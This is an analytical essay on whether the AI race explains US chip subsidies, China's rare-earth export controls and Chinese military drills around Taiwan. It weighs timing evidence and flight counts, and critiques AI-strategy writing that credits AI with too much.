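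Even so, policy overall is moving towards AI. Cytera (2026) argued in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* that Washington now aims to strengthen a broad range of AI computing technology instead of subsidising contract chipmakers. AI also raises the cost of the 2022 law without any new decision by Congress, because the law's tax credit has no cap and companies collect more of it when they build more factories for AI chips. Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025.

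ITIF's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Need To Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) described the CHIPS Act's tax credit as more important than its better-known grants. According to the report, the Act had helped to stimulate $540 billion of investment in more than 100 projects, including 17 new factories. The report also cited a forecast that the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity for logic chips finer than 10 nanometres by 2032. Some of that investment would have come without the Act, since AI companies were buying every advanced processor TSMC could make.

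AI demand better explains how many chip factories companies build than where they build them. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $165 billion. Its American customers, including Nvidia, wanted more chips, but they would have bought the same chips from Taiwan. Trump had threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips a few weeks earlier, and TSMC, which had chosen Arizona in May 2020, already had subsidies and a site there. Without AI there would probably be fewer factories under construction in Arizona, but there would still be some.

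### The verdict

The United States would almost certainly have subsidised chip factories without AI. The law's sponsors had enough other reasons, governments with little at stake in AI did the same, and in the debates legislators linked AI to a different part of the bill. This case is much clearer than the export controls.

AI had little effect on the timing or original size of the 2022 law. If large language models had arrived three years late, carmakers would still have run out of chips in 2021 and the Senate would still have voted for about $52 billion. Since 2023, AI has increased support through the tax credit in the United States and new budgets in Japan. It may also have enlarged China's third round, although nobody can separate that from the effect of American controls.

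AI was one reason governments favoured advanced chips in 2022, but their dependence on Taiwan would probably have been reason enough. AI has had more influence on the form of support since 2025, as governments have begun to design programmes around AI computing. But Washington took its most unusual step, buying part of Intel, more because of the company's troubles and Trump's wish for a return on public money than because of AI.

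## Are China's rare-earth controls part of AI competition?

China has few advanced chips to withhold from the United States, but it supplies most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and chipmaking machines. Since 2023 its government has restricted exports of a growing list of minerals, and in October 2025 it mentioned AI in one of the rules. As usual with Chinese decisions, the evidence about motive is mostly the timing and wording of the rules.

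### Why China has the lead

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry: scandium, yttrium and the 15 elements called lanthanides. Most are fairly common, but they seldom occur in rich deposits and are hard to separate from one another. China mined 270,000 tonnes in 2025 and the United States 51,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). China's lead is larger in the later stages of production. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), China did 91% of refining in 2024 and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets, up from about half in 2005.

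*Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, explains how geology and policy both helped China's rare-earth industry. Southern China has shallow clays containing the scarcer, heavier rare earths, which small mines can extract cheaply, though with heavy pollution. In 1985 the government began refunding tax on exports. Once Chinese manufacturers needed the metals themselves, it began restricting exports instead, with quotas in 1999 and duties in 2007. China was limiting rare-earth exports 18 years before it had a national AI plan.

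Most demand for rare earths has little to do with AI. Electric car motors and wind turbine generators use rare-earth magnets, and weapons makers use them in guidance, radar and flight controls, as S&P Global noted. Chip factories also need rare earths. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, dysprosium keeps the magnets in chipmaking machines working at high temperatures, and yttrium compounds protect the chambers where factories etch chips.

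### The quarrel of 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler rammed Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain and on 19 September extended the detention. Two days later, Japanese companies reported that rare earths had stopped leaving China. Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, Johnston (2013) doubted that China had embargoed rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. An order from the top should have cut imports of every kind of rare earth at every Japanese port. Johnston checked six categories at four ports and found that imports rose in 46% of the category-port pairs from August to September and in 17% from September to October. Imports could also have fallen without an embargo because China had cut its export quota for the year by 40%, as Ifri, a French research institute, pointed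 out at the time.

Wang, Cook and Teixeira replied that monthly figures can hide a stoppage of a week or two. All 31 trading firms in a Japanese government survey had run into obstacles, and traders had not expected exporters to use up their quotas until late October at the earliest. The survey is the better evidence, because a short stoppage could easily leave uneven monthly figures, but unfilled quotas would not obstruct 31 firms at once. In this dispute, which did not involve AI, officials probably held up shipments, though Wang and colleagues thought the officials had improvised.

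### What came just before each restriction

Three hypotheses could explain the recent controls:

- Trade retaliation: officials acted mainly to gain leverage over tariffs and other trade measures, and would have done much the same if Washington had left chips alone.
- An answer to chip controls: officials acted mainly because the United States and its allies restricted chips and chipmaking tools.
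- AI competition: officials acted mainly to slow other countries' AI, and would have wanted to do so even without American chip controls.

| Chinese act | What came just before | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on chipmaking tools | 3 days |
| October 2023: licences for graphite | Tighter US chip controls | 3 days |
| December 2024: ban on selling the US gallium, germanium and antimony | Tighter US chip controls | 1 day |
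| February 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals | New US tariffs on China | Same day |
| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | New US tariffs on nearly every country | 2 days |
| October 2025: wider rare-earth controls | Additions to a US export blacklist | 1 day |

Of China's seven important steps, only the 2024 licences for antimony had no obvious trigger. If Washington or an ally took a major step against Chinese trade or technology every month, a Chinese step timed at random would come within three days of one about 10% of the time, so chance can't account for the other six. If China had been following a plan to slow foreign AI, it would have had no reason to wait for these occasions.

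The first three acts fit the chip hypothesis best. Gallium and germanium are not rare earths, but they go into radar, LEDs, night-vision equipment and some fast chips. When China announced export licences for them, its Foreign Ministry said the licences targeted no country. But the state newspaper China Daily (2023) called the timing telling, and Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, said the licences were "just a start" if countries kept up their pressure on China (*China's chipmaking export curbs 'just a start', Beijing adviser warns*, Lincoln Daily News).

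The April 2025 licensing rules fit trade retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry gave only national security and non-proliferation as reasons in *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025), but it would have given these reasons under any of the hypotheses. *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, from the think tank CSIS, attributed the rules to Trump's tariffs and the December 2024 ban to American chip controls.

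### AI in the rules of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce issued six announcements restricting exports of five more rare earths, refining equipment and technology, batteries and industrial diamonds. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence before shipping certain magnets and chipmaking materials between other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The ministry would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users. It would decide case by case on supplies for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer, memory chips of 256 layers or more, and the tools and materials used to produce either, and on supplies for AI research with potential military uses.

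If AI competition had been the main reason, the ministry would probably have treated AI more harshly. It refused licences by default only for weapons and military users, whereas in 2022 BIS normally refused China the fastest processors. Slowing foreign AI also wouldn't have been much of a reason to restrict car batteries.

The AI clause appears to be copied from American rules. Geopolitechs called its wording almost identical to that of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The notice had other American features, including one that extended licence refusals to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) said this mirrored a US rule issued on 29 September. Officials copying American rules to make a point could hardly have left out chips and AI, so the clause is weak evidence that China wanted to slow anyone's AI.

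China did not copy the American rule exactly, since its limit for flash memory was 256 layers and BIS had set its 2022 limit at 128. By 2025 the leading foreign makers were moving past 256 layers, so the Chinese limit would have caught their newest products and spared many older ones. This suggests the drafters also chose targets where the controls could do harm. Case-by-case review would have served that purpose by letting Beijing withhold or release a foreign chipmaker's supplies as negotiations required.

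The reasons MOFCOM gave three days later point to the trade dispute. A spokesperson cited military uses of rare earths and complained that the United States had added one restriction after another in the 20 days since trade talks in Madrid, including the ownership rule and port fees on Chinese ships. The spokesperson also objected to American chip controls but didn't mention AI, though that omission is only weak evidence about motive.

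China gave itself the power to control foreign-made goods in regulations published in October 2024, a year before it used that power on rare earths. The events after Madrid therefore explain when China used the power better than they explain why the power existed.

### What the truce revealed

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, China then suspended the six announcements from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, and paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. Most of Notice 61 had not yet taken effect.

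As the year ended, China extended both pauses into January 2027. On 9 November 2026 it extended the first to 10 January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), and on 24 November it extended the second to 27 January (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

Other restrictions stayed in force throughout. China still forbids sales of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). It also requires licences for the seven rare earths it put under control in April 2025 (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). These licences have not stopped the trade. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that in the six months after the truce China exported more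 rare-earth magnets than in any of the previous four years, though it distributed them unevenly among its trading partners.

Beijing traded away its AI clause within a month but has kept its ban on military users. It would hardly have given up the clause so soon if it had restricted minerals mainly to slow American AI.

Beijing extended its pause on the gallium and germanium ban on 24 November 2026, which also counts against the chip hypothesis. Eight days earlier, BIS had filed its rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted AI chips abroad. Beijing could have answered by letting the ban resume on 27 November. The extension came a week after another meeting between Xi and Trump, and officials evidently cared more about the trade talks than about answering the rule, at least for the time being.

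China's controls on Japan also seem to have more to do with Taiwan than with AI. When Japan restricted its sales of chipmaking tools in 2023, China imposed no mineral ban aimed at Japan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence. On 6 January 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military, and by May several heavy rare earths and gallium had not reached Japan for months, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China’s Rare Earth Restrictions on Japan Revive Fears of Economic Coercion* (2026).

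### Can AI be a cause at one remove?

AI was one reason for American chip controls, and China restricted some minerals in reply, but it doesn't follow that AI caused the reply. In an example that philosophers use, a dog bites a man's right hand the day before he sets off a bomb, so he presses the button with his left. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the button with that hand caused the explosion, but he would have set off the bomb anyway. Likewise, if AI affected only which chips the United States restricted, and China would have restricted minerals in reply to any large set of chip controls, then AI did not cause China's restrictions.

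The December 2024 ban is the best case for an indirect effect of AI. The day before, the United States had restricted chipmaking tools, software and high-bandwidth memory (Fortune (2024)). AI was the main reason to restrict the memory, but the United States would probably have kept tightening its limits on tools anyway. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China would not have imposed the ban without those measures, and a 40% chance that without AI the United States would have done nothing harsh enough to provoke it. The chance that the ban depended on AI by this route is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. An analyst who treats every chip control as AI policy would leave out the second figure and get 90%.

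Adding AI and chip controls as separate causes counts AI twice, because AI's 36% is already part of the 90% for chip controls. A direct Chinese wish to slow American AI would be a separate route, but the two chances still couldn't simply be added, since in some cases both routes would apply. If there were an independent 10% chance that the ban depended on such a wish, the total would be about 42% rather than 46%.

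Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. The AI clause in China's October 2025 controls resembles American rules because Chinese officials copied them, so it isn't independent evidence that AI motivated both governments. China's anger at a chip rule also doesn't show why the United States wrote it.

The other controls have weaker links to AI. Tariffs prompted the February and April 2025 controls. The October 2025 controls followed an ownership rule that covered thousands of Chinese companies, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

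### The verdict

China would almost certainly have restricted rare-earth exports without AI. It had done so for industrial reasons since 1999, probably did so over disputed islands in 2010, and did so again over Taiwan in 2026. But the 2023 licensing requirements for gallium, germanium and graphite and the December 2024 ban probably would not have happened without foreign chip controls. AI may have been indirectly necessary for some of these measures, but more likely than not it wasn't.

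American actions and the trade truce explain when China tightened and relaxed its controls. AI affected that timing only where it had affected the timing of American chip rules. It probably broadened the American measures that provoked China's December 2024 ban, which may have made the ban harsher.

AI's largest effect was on the form of the controls, but even that effect was small. Officials included advanced chips and military AI in October 2025 partly because American rules did and partly because a threat to chip supplies would hurt. The AI boom made that threat more valuable in bargaining. The choice of gallium and germanium suited a dispute over chips, but AI processors are made mainly of silicon.

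The pauses end on 10 and 27 January 2027. If China restores the controls because the trade talks have failed, that will fit this conclusion. If the talks are going well and China restores the controls anyway in response to a new chip rule, chip controls will look like a more important cause, and AI a slightly more important one.

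## Do Chinese drills around Taiwan follow the AI race?

China answered several American chip controls by restricting mineral exports. It has also put military pressure on Taiwan, which makes nearly all the world's most advanced processors, including those that train AI models. Since August 2022, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have staged large drills around the island.

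Some think AI has made Taiwan more valuable, so China presses harder to gain TSMC's factories or deny them to the United States. Others think Taiwan's chip industry is a "silicon shield" that holds China back, because a war would wreck plants that China needs too. The journalist Craig Addison used that phrase as a book title in 2001, long before large language models. If the first view is right, Chinese pressure should have grown as AI chips became more valuable, whereas under the second China should have become more careful, at least about starting a war.

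### Crises before chips

The dispute dates from 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war moved its government to Taiwan. Beijing has claimed the island ever since. In 1954 China's army shelled Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island a few kilometres from the mainland, and in early 1955 it captured a smaller island group farther north. It bombarded Kinmen again in 1958. After Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited an American university in 1995, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and it did so again in March 1996, just before the island's first direct presidential election.

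TSMC did not exist in the 1950s and was still well behind the leading chipmakers in 1996, so chips played no part in any of these crises. Nor do they explain why China did not invade in the decades between the crises.

But these crises do not explain the recent increase. China staged no drills on the scale of 1996 for the next 26 years, then held eight large ones in less than three and a half years. AI is one possible cause of the change around 2022.

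### What came before each drill

| Date | Name | What came just before | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 August 2022 | None | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | 2 days |
| 8–10 April 2023 | Joint Sword | President Tsai Ing-wen meets Pelosi's successor in the United States | 3 days |
| 19 August 2023, with live fire on 24–25 August | Joint patrol exercise | Vice-President Lai Ching-te stops in the United States | 3 days |
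| 23–24 May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | Lai becomes president | 3 days |
| 14 October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech | 4 days |
| 9–11 December 2024 | Unannounced | Lai returns from a Pacific tour with stops in Hawaii and Guam | 3 days |
| 1–2 April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai sets out 17 security measures | 19 days |
| 29–30 December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Washington announces $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan | About 12 days |

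This list combines the seven drills in the Takshashila Institution's *Sounding the Bugle* with the unannounced one in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Tracker of China's military exercises around Taiwan*. Stricter definitions give fewer drills. *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, counts Justice Mission as only the fifth round of joint exercises since Pelosi's visit.

The Takshashila Institution quotes Chinese officials and military commentators explaining the seven announced drills. They complained about separatism, Lai, American arms and foreign interference, and none mentioned chips or AI. This is only weak evidence against an AI motive, because a government that wanted TSMC's factories would still prefer to talk about sovereignty. It is slightly stronger because Beijing did mention chips and AI in its October 2025 mineral rules, when it wanted to make a threat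 over them.

The dates of the drills are better evidence. The United States tightened its chip controls substantially in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. If China used drills to contest AI chips, some should have come soon after these measures, but only the December 2024 drill came within a month. It began a week after the new controls and three days after Lai's return from abroad, and Beijing had already responded to the controls by banning mineral sales. China restricted minerals after chip controls and held drills after political events in Taiwan.

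China objected to Pelosi's visit itself, and it reacted in the same way when Tsai met the next speaker eight months later. An analyst looking for a link to chips could still find one, since the US Senate had voted to subsidise chip factories days before the visit, and Pelosi had lunch in Taipei with TSMC's founder, Morris Chang.

### Testing the political trigger

The political explanation needs testing as much as the AI one, and the strongest challenge to it comes from Nathan Attrill, an analyst at ASPI. His review of a year of data on Chinese activity, in *Taiwan*, found that holidays, weather, training cycles and China's own political calendar explained the rises and falls in 2025 better than events in Taipei or Washington did. Activity fell during three typhoons, over Chinese holidays and during a Communist Party plenum. It did not noticeably fall before Taiwan's recall elections that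 summer, when Beijing might have been expected to avoid alienating voters. Many days of high activity had no visible trigger, and many provocative events drew no response.

Attrill also argued that neither 2025 drill was likely to be a reaction to events days earlier, because joint operations on that scale take too long to prepare. Both drills followed quiet periods, and officials gave vague reasons for them. Attrill called this "opportunistic justification", meaning that the PLA plans an exercise and officials attach a grievance to it later.

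The gaps in the table fit this account for 2025 but not for the earlier years. If Taiwan or the United States did something as provocative as these events once a month, a drill at a random time would come within four days after one about 13% of the time, so six such drills in a row would be almost impossible by chance. Even with weekly provocations, the chance of six in a row would be only about 3%. The timing of the two 2025 drills could more easily be chance, because with monthly provocations a random drill would come within 12 days after one 40% of the time and within 19 days 63% of the time. The political trigger is well supported for 2022 to 2024 and unproven for 2025. Attrill found that the link with outside events was easiest to see up to 2022 and had largely gone by 2025, though the drills suggest that it lasted until the end of 2024.

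A drill can also be both planned in advance and timed to a political event. The dates of Lai's inauguration and National Day speech were known well beforehand, and newspapers had reported Pelosi's plans weeks before her visit. The PLA could have prepared an exercise as part of a longer plan and waited for an occasion to launch it, as with the "streetcars" of the Vietnam War.

The absence of one expected drill is harder to explain by schedules alone. The name Strait Thunder-2025A implied that a "2025B" would follow, and many observers expected it after Lai's speech in October 2025. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, suggested that it never came partly because Lai left out the line that the two sides are "not subordinate to each other", which Beijing particularly dislikes. They also linked the December drill to the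 arms sale, which Chinese state media had named as one of the reasons for it.

Most ordinary flights are not reactions to political events. CSIS's *2022 in ADIZ Violations* classed only 8.8% of the days with Chinese flights into Taiwan's air defence zone in 2021 as reactions to events, and 20.5% in 2022. If Attrill is right, the PLA uses the rest to practise for a war over Taiwan. That purpose is as old as the dispute, but in principle a new interest in AI chips could have made the practice more urgent. The number of flights is one way to check.

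### Two counts of flights

Taiwan's defence ministry publishes two main figures. One is the number of sorties (single flights by military aircraft) into the island's air defence identification zone, an area beyond its territorial airspace where Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves. The other, published only since August 2022, is the total number of Chinese military aircraft the ministry detects around the island.

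| Year | Entries into the zone | All sorties detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 (southwest only) | Not published |
| 2021 | About 960 | Not published |
| 2022 | About 1,730 | Published from August |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,711 |
| 2024 | 3,070 | 5,105 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | More than 5,400 |

Mixing the counts gives dramatic results. In February 2026, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported, Taiwan's ruling party said that incursions had risen nearly fifteenfold in five years, from 380 to 5,709. But its figures up to 2022 match the first count and those from 2023 match the second. The apparent near-tripling between 2022 and 2023 comes from the switch, because entries into the zone fell slightly that year. On the first count alone, the rise since 2020 is about tenfold. Even that is a little too high, since the 2020 figure covers only the southwest of the zone, according to DefenceTalk. (The entries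 for a single year also vary between sources. ASPI's *China's military coercion of Taiwan* gives 3,615 for 2024.)

The steep rise began too early for the AI boom to explain it. ASPI dates the increase in flights to the period after Tsai's election in 2016, the year before China published its AI plan. Entries into the zone multiplied by about two and a half in 2021 and nearly doubled in 2022, before ChatGPT. In 2023, when AI became a major topic for governments, entries did not grow.

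They then jumped by 80% in 2024. Lin and colleagues dated the change to May, when Lai took office. From then until the end of 2025, the monthly average was more than double that of the previous 28 months. Ma and Tang (2025), in *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024*, thought training mattered as well as politics. Days with at least 30 aircraft became more frequent in April, before the inauguration, which they took as a sign of an existing plan. But Lai had won the election in January, so the PLA could have taken his win into account when planning for the spring.

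Ma and Tang's other finding is harder to reconcile with an urgent new motive. The PLA flew only 8% more sorties around Taiwan in 2024 than in 2023, but sent a much larger share of them across the median line, the informal boundary down the middle of the strait. They concluded that the air force command facing Taiwan was probably already flying about as much as it could in peacetime.

At most 54% of the entries in 2025 were above the 2022 level. That 54% can't all be attributed to AI, because dates or official statements link it to Lai's presidency, larger American arms sales and more demanding training.

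### Faster AI, fewer flights

AI advanced faster in 2026 than in any earlier year, and Chinese military flights around Taiwan fell by about half. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, from the Taiwan Security Monitor at George Mason University, lists the sorties detected each month from January to November as 270, 190, 173, 229, 274, 208, 260, 173, 255, 232 and 294. The total is 2,558, compared with 4,971 in the same months of 2025. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The gap was narrower in the autumn but still clear.

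| Sorties detected | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 447 | 444 | 255 |
| October | 543 | 318 | 232 |
| November | 420 | 402 | 294 |

(The figure for October 2024 includes 153 aircraft on the day of Joint Sword-2024B.)

Until 2025, AI was advancing and Chinese flights around Taiwan were increasing. In 2026, AI kept advancing but the flights decreased. This rules out the simple claim that the PLA flies more as AI advances, but AI could still have pushed Beijing towards more flights while something stronger reduced them.

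Several explanations for the fall in flights have nothing to do with AI. In January 2026 China's leaders placed two of its most senior officers, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation. A scholar quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Chinese warplane lull around Taiwan tied to politics, fuel* thought the purge might have disrupted command and made leaders nervous about armed aircraft while they were gathered in Beijing. The timing fits, but The Strategist's *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* asked why a purge would stop routine flights but not naval patrols. Drew Thompson, writing as chinadrew, also wrote in *The PLA has stopped flying aircraft close to Taiwan* that flights had kept rising through years of earlier purges.

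China's annual legislative meetings in March are a better explanation for the most noticeable lull. Reed, Walberg and colleagues, in *All Quiet in the Taiwan Strait?*, reported that Taiwan had detected no aircraft from 27 February to 5 March. Morris, in *China 5*, thought the meetings were the most likely cause, although the 11-day pause was the longest since at least 2020. But the meetings take place every year, so they can't explain why all of 2026 was quieter.

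Better relations with Washington can explain the drop in Chinese military flights near Taiwan. They top the list of reasons in a South China Morning Post analysis, Zhang's *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (2026), as summarised by Taiwan's news agency in *中共擾台軍機減半* (CNA, 2026). The list also includes unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei, the purge and a change of strategy. The daily counts support the link to relations with Washington. Connell's *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (2026) and the monthly updates before it record no aircraft on 14 and 15 May, when Trump met Xi in Beijing, and only 15 sorties in the five days from 24 September, during and after Xi's visit to Washington. In the week of the November summit in Shenzhen, there were about four sorties a day.

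The same updates also support Attrill. No aircraft appeared for three days during China's October holiday, or for four days as a typhoon approached later that month. None appeared on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. China may have held back because of the vote, which would count against Attrill's finding about the 2025 elections, but October had seven days without aircraft, so one more is weak evidence of restraint.

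The fall in flights is weak evidence for the silicon shield, because although China seemed to grow more careful in the air as chips grew more valuable, it did not do so at sea. Taiwan counted 165 Chinese coastguard and other official ships in October, compared with at most 46 in any month from January to May. Since June the Chinese coastguard has kept up patrols east of the island, and by the end of November it and other government vessels had made 72 incursions that year. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026) reports that Taiwan's annual review described Beijing as tightening its grip on the air and sea nearby. Ships are slower and less dramatic than fighter jets and cause less trouble before a summit, which explains the shift better than a new concern for TSMC's factories.

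### One exercise or several?

China did not name its last large operation of the year, and observers disagree about whether it was a single event. A senior Taiwanese security official said China had massed more than 100 naval and coastguard vessels across the region in early November (Lee and Blanchard 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*). In this account, fleets from three of China's regional commands worked together and practised attacks on other militaries and on cities, including Taiwan's. The official thought the aim was to frighten Taiwan and others before the Shenzhen summit without provoking a diplomatic reaction. China said its aircraft carrier was on routine exercises not directed at any country.

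Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, written for CSIS, judged that the surge in October and November was probably several overlapping operations. If so, the year had no large exercise, rather than one. The motive may also differ, since a single exercise timed for a summit would be intimidation, whereas several that happened to coincide would look more like the end of a training year.

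The Taiwanese official had an interest in sounding the alarm, and spoke anonymously. The detail about three fleets is the most useful, because ships from different commands wouldn't normally need to coordinate outside a planned joint operation. But a foreign intelligence source told Lee and Blanchard that China usually drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. ASPI counted about 90 vessels in the unannounced drill of December 2024, and Lin and colleagues reported more than 100 in early December 2025. Most of the ships were also far from Taiwan, whose defence ministry detected an average of fewer than eight Chinese warships a day around the island in November.

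Neither account involves AI. The most important AI measure that month, the American rule on rented chips, appeared on 16 November, after the deployment had begun to shrink, so it can't have triggered the deployment. The PLA didn't respond to the rule with a show of force in the air either. There were few flights that week, which was the week of the summit.

### Drills and invasion are different decisions

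An invasion of Taiwan would put TSMC's factories at risk, but a drill doesn't, so hope of capturing them or fear of destroying them gives Beijing little reason to hold a drill or refrain from one. AI could therefore matter a great deal to a decision about war without visibly affecting China's drills.

It is not clear whether Taiwan's chip factories make a Chinese attack more or less likely. A successful invader could well be unable to run them, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. A country that was losing the AI race might find it more attractive to destroy or isolate the factories than to capture them. American controls already stop factories in Taiwan from making the fastest AI processors for Chinese customers, so China would lose less than the United States if those production lines stopped.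 In this respect the controls weaken the protection that Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Each new TSMC plant in Arizona also gradually weakens that protection by reducing American dependence on the island.

China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, though, and losing them would be only part of the harm it would suffer in a war. Beijing would also expect heavy casualties, sanctions, lost trade and possibly a fight with the United States. A leader willing to accept all that is unlikely to be deterred by a chip shortage.

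The lack of an invasion is weak evidence that the shield works. Suppose the chance of peace in any year is 99% with the shield and 98% without it. Ten years of peace would then multiply the odds that the shield works by only 1.1. China also did not invade during the decades when Taiwan had no chips worth fighting over.

The targets in the drills are consistent with both an AI motive and an older one. In April 2025 the PLA simulated a rocket attack on a terminal in southern Taiwan that receives liquefied natural gas, and in December it practised blockading the main ports. Chip factories need a great deal of electricity, and Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported gas, so the drills could be practice for shutting TSMC down. But any plan to force an island to surrender would begin with its fuel and its ports. A rehearsal of seizing the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its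 headquarters, would be much better evidence of an AI motive, and no account of the eight drills describes one.

### The verdict

China would almost certainly have held large drills around Taiwan without AI. Beijing's claim to the island goes back to 1949, it used force or missiles in the dispute in the 1950s and 1990s, and its military flights near the island began to increase before AI became a high-level policy concern in China. The official reasons for the drills don't mention AI, and the events that prompted them didn't involve it.

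AI had little or no direct effect on when the drills happened or how large they were. Taiwanese and American politics set the dates of most drills from 2022 to 2024. The PLA's own schedule probably mattered more in 2025, and summits helped determine when flights paused in 2026. AI may have contributed indirectly to the calm of 2026, since chips were one of the things Washington and Beijing were bargaining over during their truce, along with tariffs and minerals.

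AI competition also explains little about the form of the drills. Encirclement, port blockades and coastguard patrols suit a campaign to isolate an island, regardless of what the island produces. The PLA wants to use AI in its operations and may already be testing it in these exercises, but that would be a change in equipment, not a reason to pressure Taiwan.

This conclusion is firmer than the one on rare earths because the counts are public and cover many years, although Beijing's deliberations are equally secret in both cases. It applies only to drills and patrols. Whether AI chips would make China more or less likely to invade remains open, and more flight data would not resolve it.

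## Why does writing on AI strategy credit AI with too much?

Taiwanese and American politics explain China's drills around Taiwan far better than the AI race does. Yet people who write about AI strategy often treat Taiwan mainly as a source of chips, and the pressure on it as part of that race. Four texts published between 2024 and 2026 make this connection without properly weighing it against the older dispute.

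### Four claims about Taiwan

Jeffrey Scott Shapiro, a former Washington prosecutor, made the most direct claim in a column for The Washington Times (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared AI with nuclear weapons and expected states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. "AI 2027" (2025) is a month-by-month story about the near future. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes what happens to Taiwan in that story.

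| Text | Claim | Evidence offered | Older cause left out or not weighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Times | AI chips are "a central reason" why Xi wants Taiwan | TSMC's market share and China's dependence on it | Beijing's claim since 1949 |
| Situational Awareness | There is an "eerie convergence" on 2027 between forecasts of AGI and of an invasion | The two dates | The Chinese military's centenary in 2027 |
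| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI chips are fuelling rivalries, as Taiwan shows | Taiwan's place in chip production | The same claim, and Taiwanese politics |
| AI 2027 | China considers invading or blockading Taiwan because America has more computing power | None, since it is a scenario | Xi's age, China's ageing population and its military build-up |

Shapiro's evidence shows what Beijing would gain from Taiwan's chip industry, but not that Beijing wants the island for that reason. Shapiro quoted no Chinese speech or document. Xi's determination to settle the dispute with Taiwan also predates the AI boom, which weakens the claim. In October 2013, more than two years before AlphaGo's victory, he told a former vice-president of Taiwan that the two sides could not keep passing their dispute down from one generation to the next. AI may still have made him more impatient.

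One way to test the word "central" is to imagine that TSMC had moved all its advanced factories to Arizona. Beijing would almost certainly still claim Taiwan, as it did for decades before TSMC existed. Shapiro half conceded this by writing that Beijing's ambitions are "not merely territorial or ideological". AI could still affect how soon Xi acts. A party document that ranked chips among the reasons for taking Taiwan would be strong evidence for Shapiro's view.

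Aschenbrenner's 2027 dates for AGI and for China's readiness to invade Taiwan have separate origins. He reached the AGI date by extrapolating the progress of AI models. American officials say Xi told the PLA to be able to invade by 2027, its centenary. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", so by his account China's leaders were not yet taking AGI seriously and can't have chosen 2027 because of it. If the two dates were connected, one should move when the other does. AI forecasters have revised their dates several times since 2024, but the PLA's date has not changed.

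Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the effect of AI chips on rivalry is "evident in places such as Taiwan". Comparing Taiwan with other places helps to test this. The Netherlands is the only source of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes most of the memory that AI chips need. China claims neither country and has not threatened to blockade either. But Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in the Himalayas in 2020, and Chinese coastguard ships have rammed Philippine boats near reefs with no chip factories. In this handful of cases, tension follows territorial claims rather than chips, though chips could still add to it where a claim exists. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommended making chips in the United States to avoid geopolitical risks in Taiwan. The idea behind this advice, that the dispute over Taiwan affects AI chips, is much better supported, because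 the dispute threatens their supply whatever started it.

AI 2027 is a scenario, so it needs only a plausible chain of events, and it would be unfair to demand documentary evidence from it. Leaving out the older causes was also fairly harmless because AI 2027 forecast that AI would transform the world within about two years. Suppose the chance of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI is 3% each year. The chance is then about 6% over two years, but 26% over ten. The essay on war timelines makes this point without the arithmetic, and asks forecasters to say so when they leave such shocks out. AI 2027 could settle the matter by giving a probability of a war over Taiwan in a world where AI stalls.

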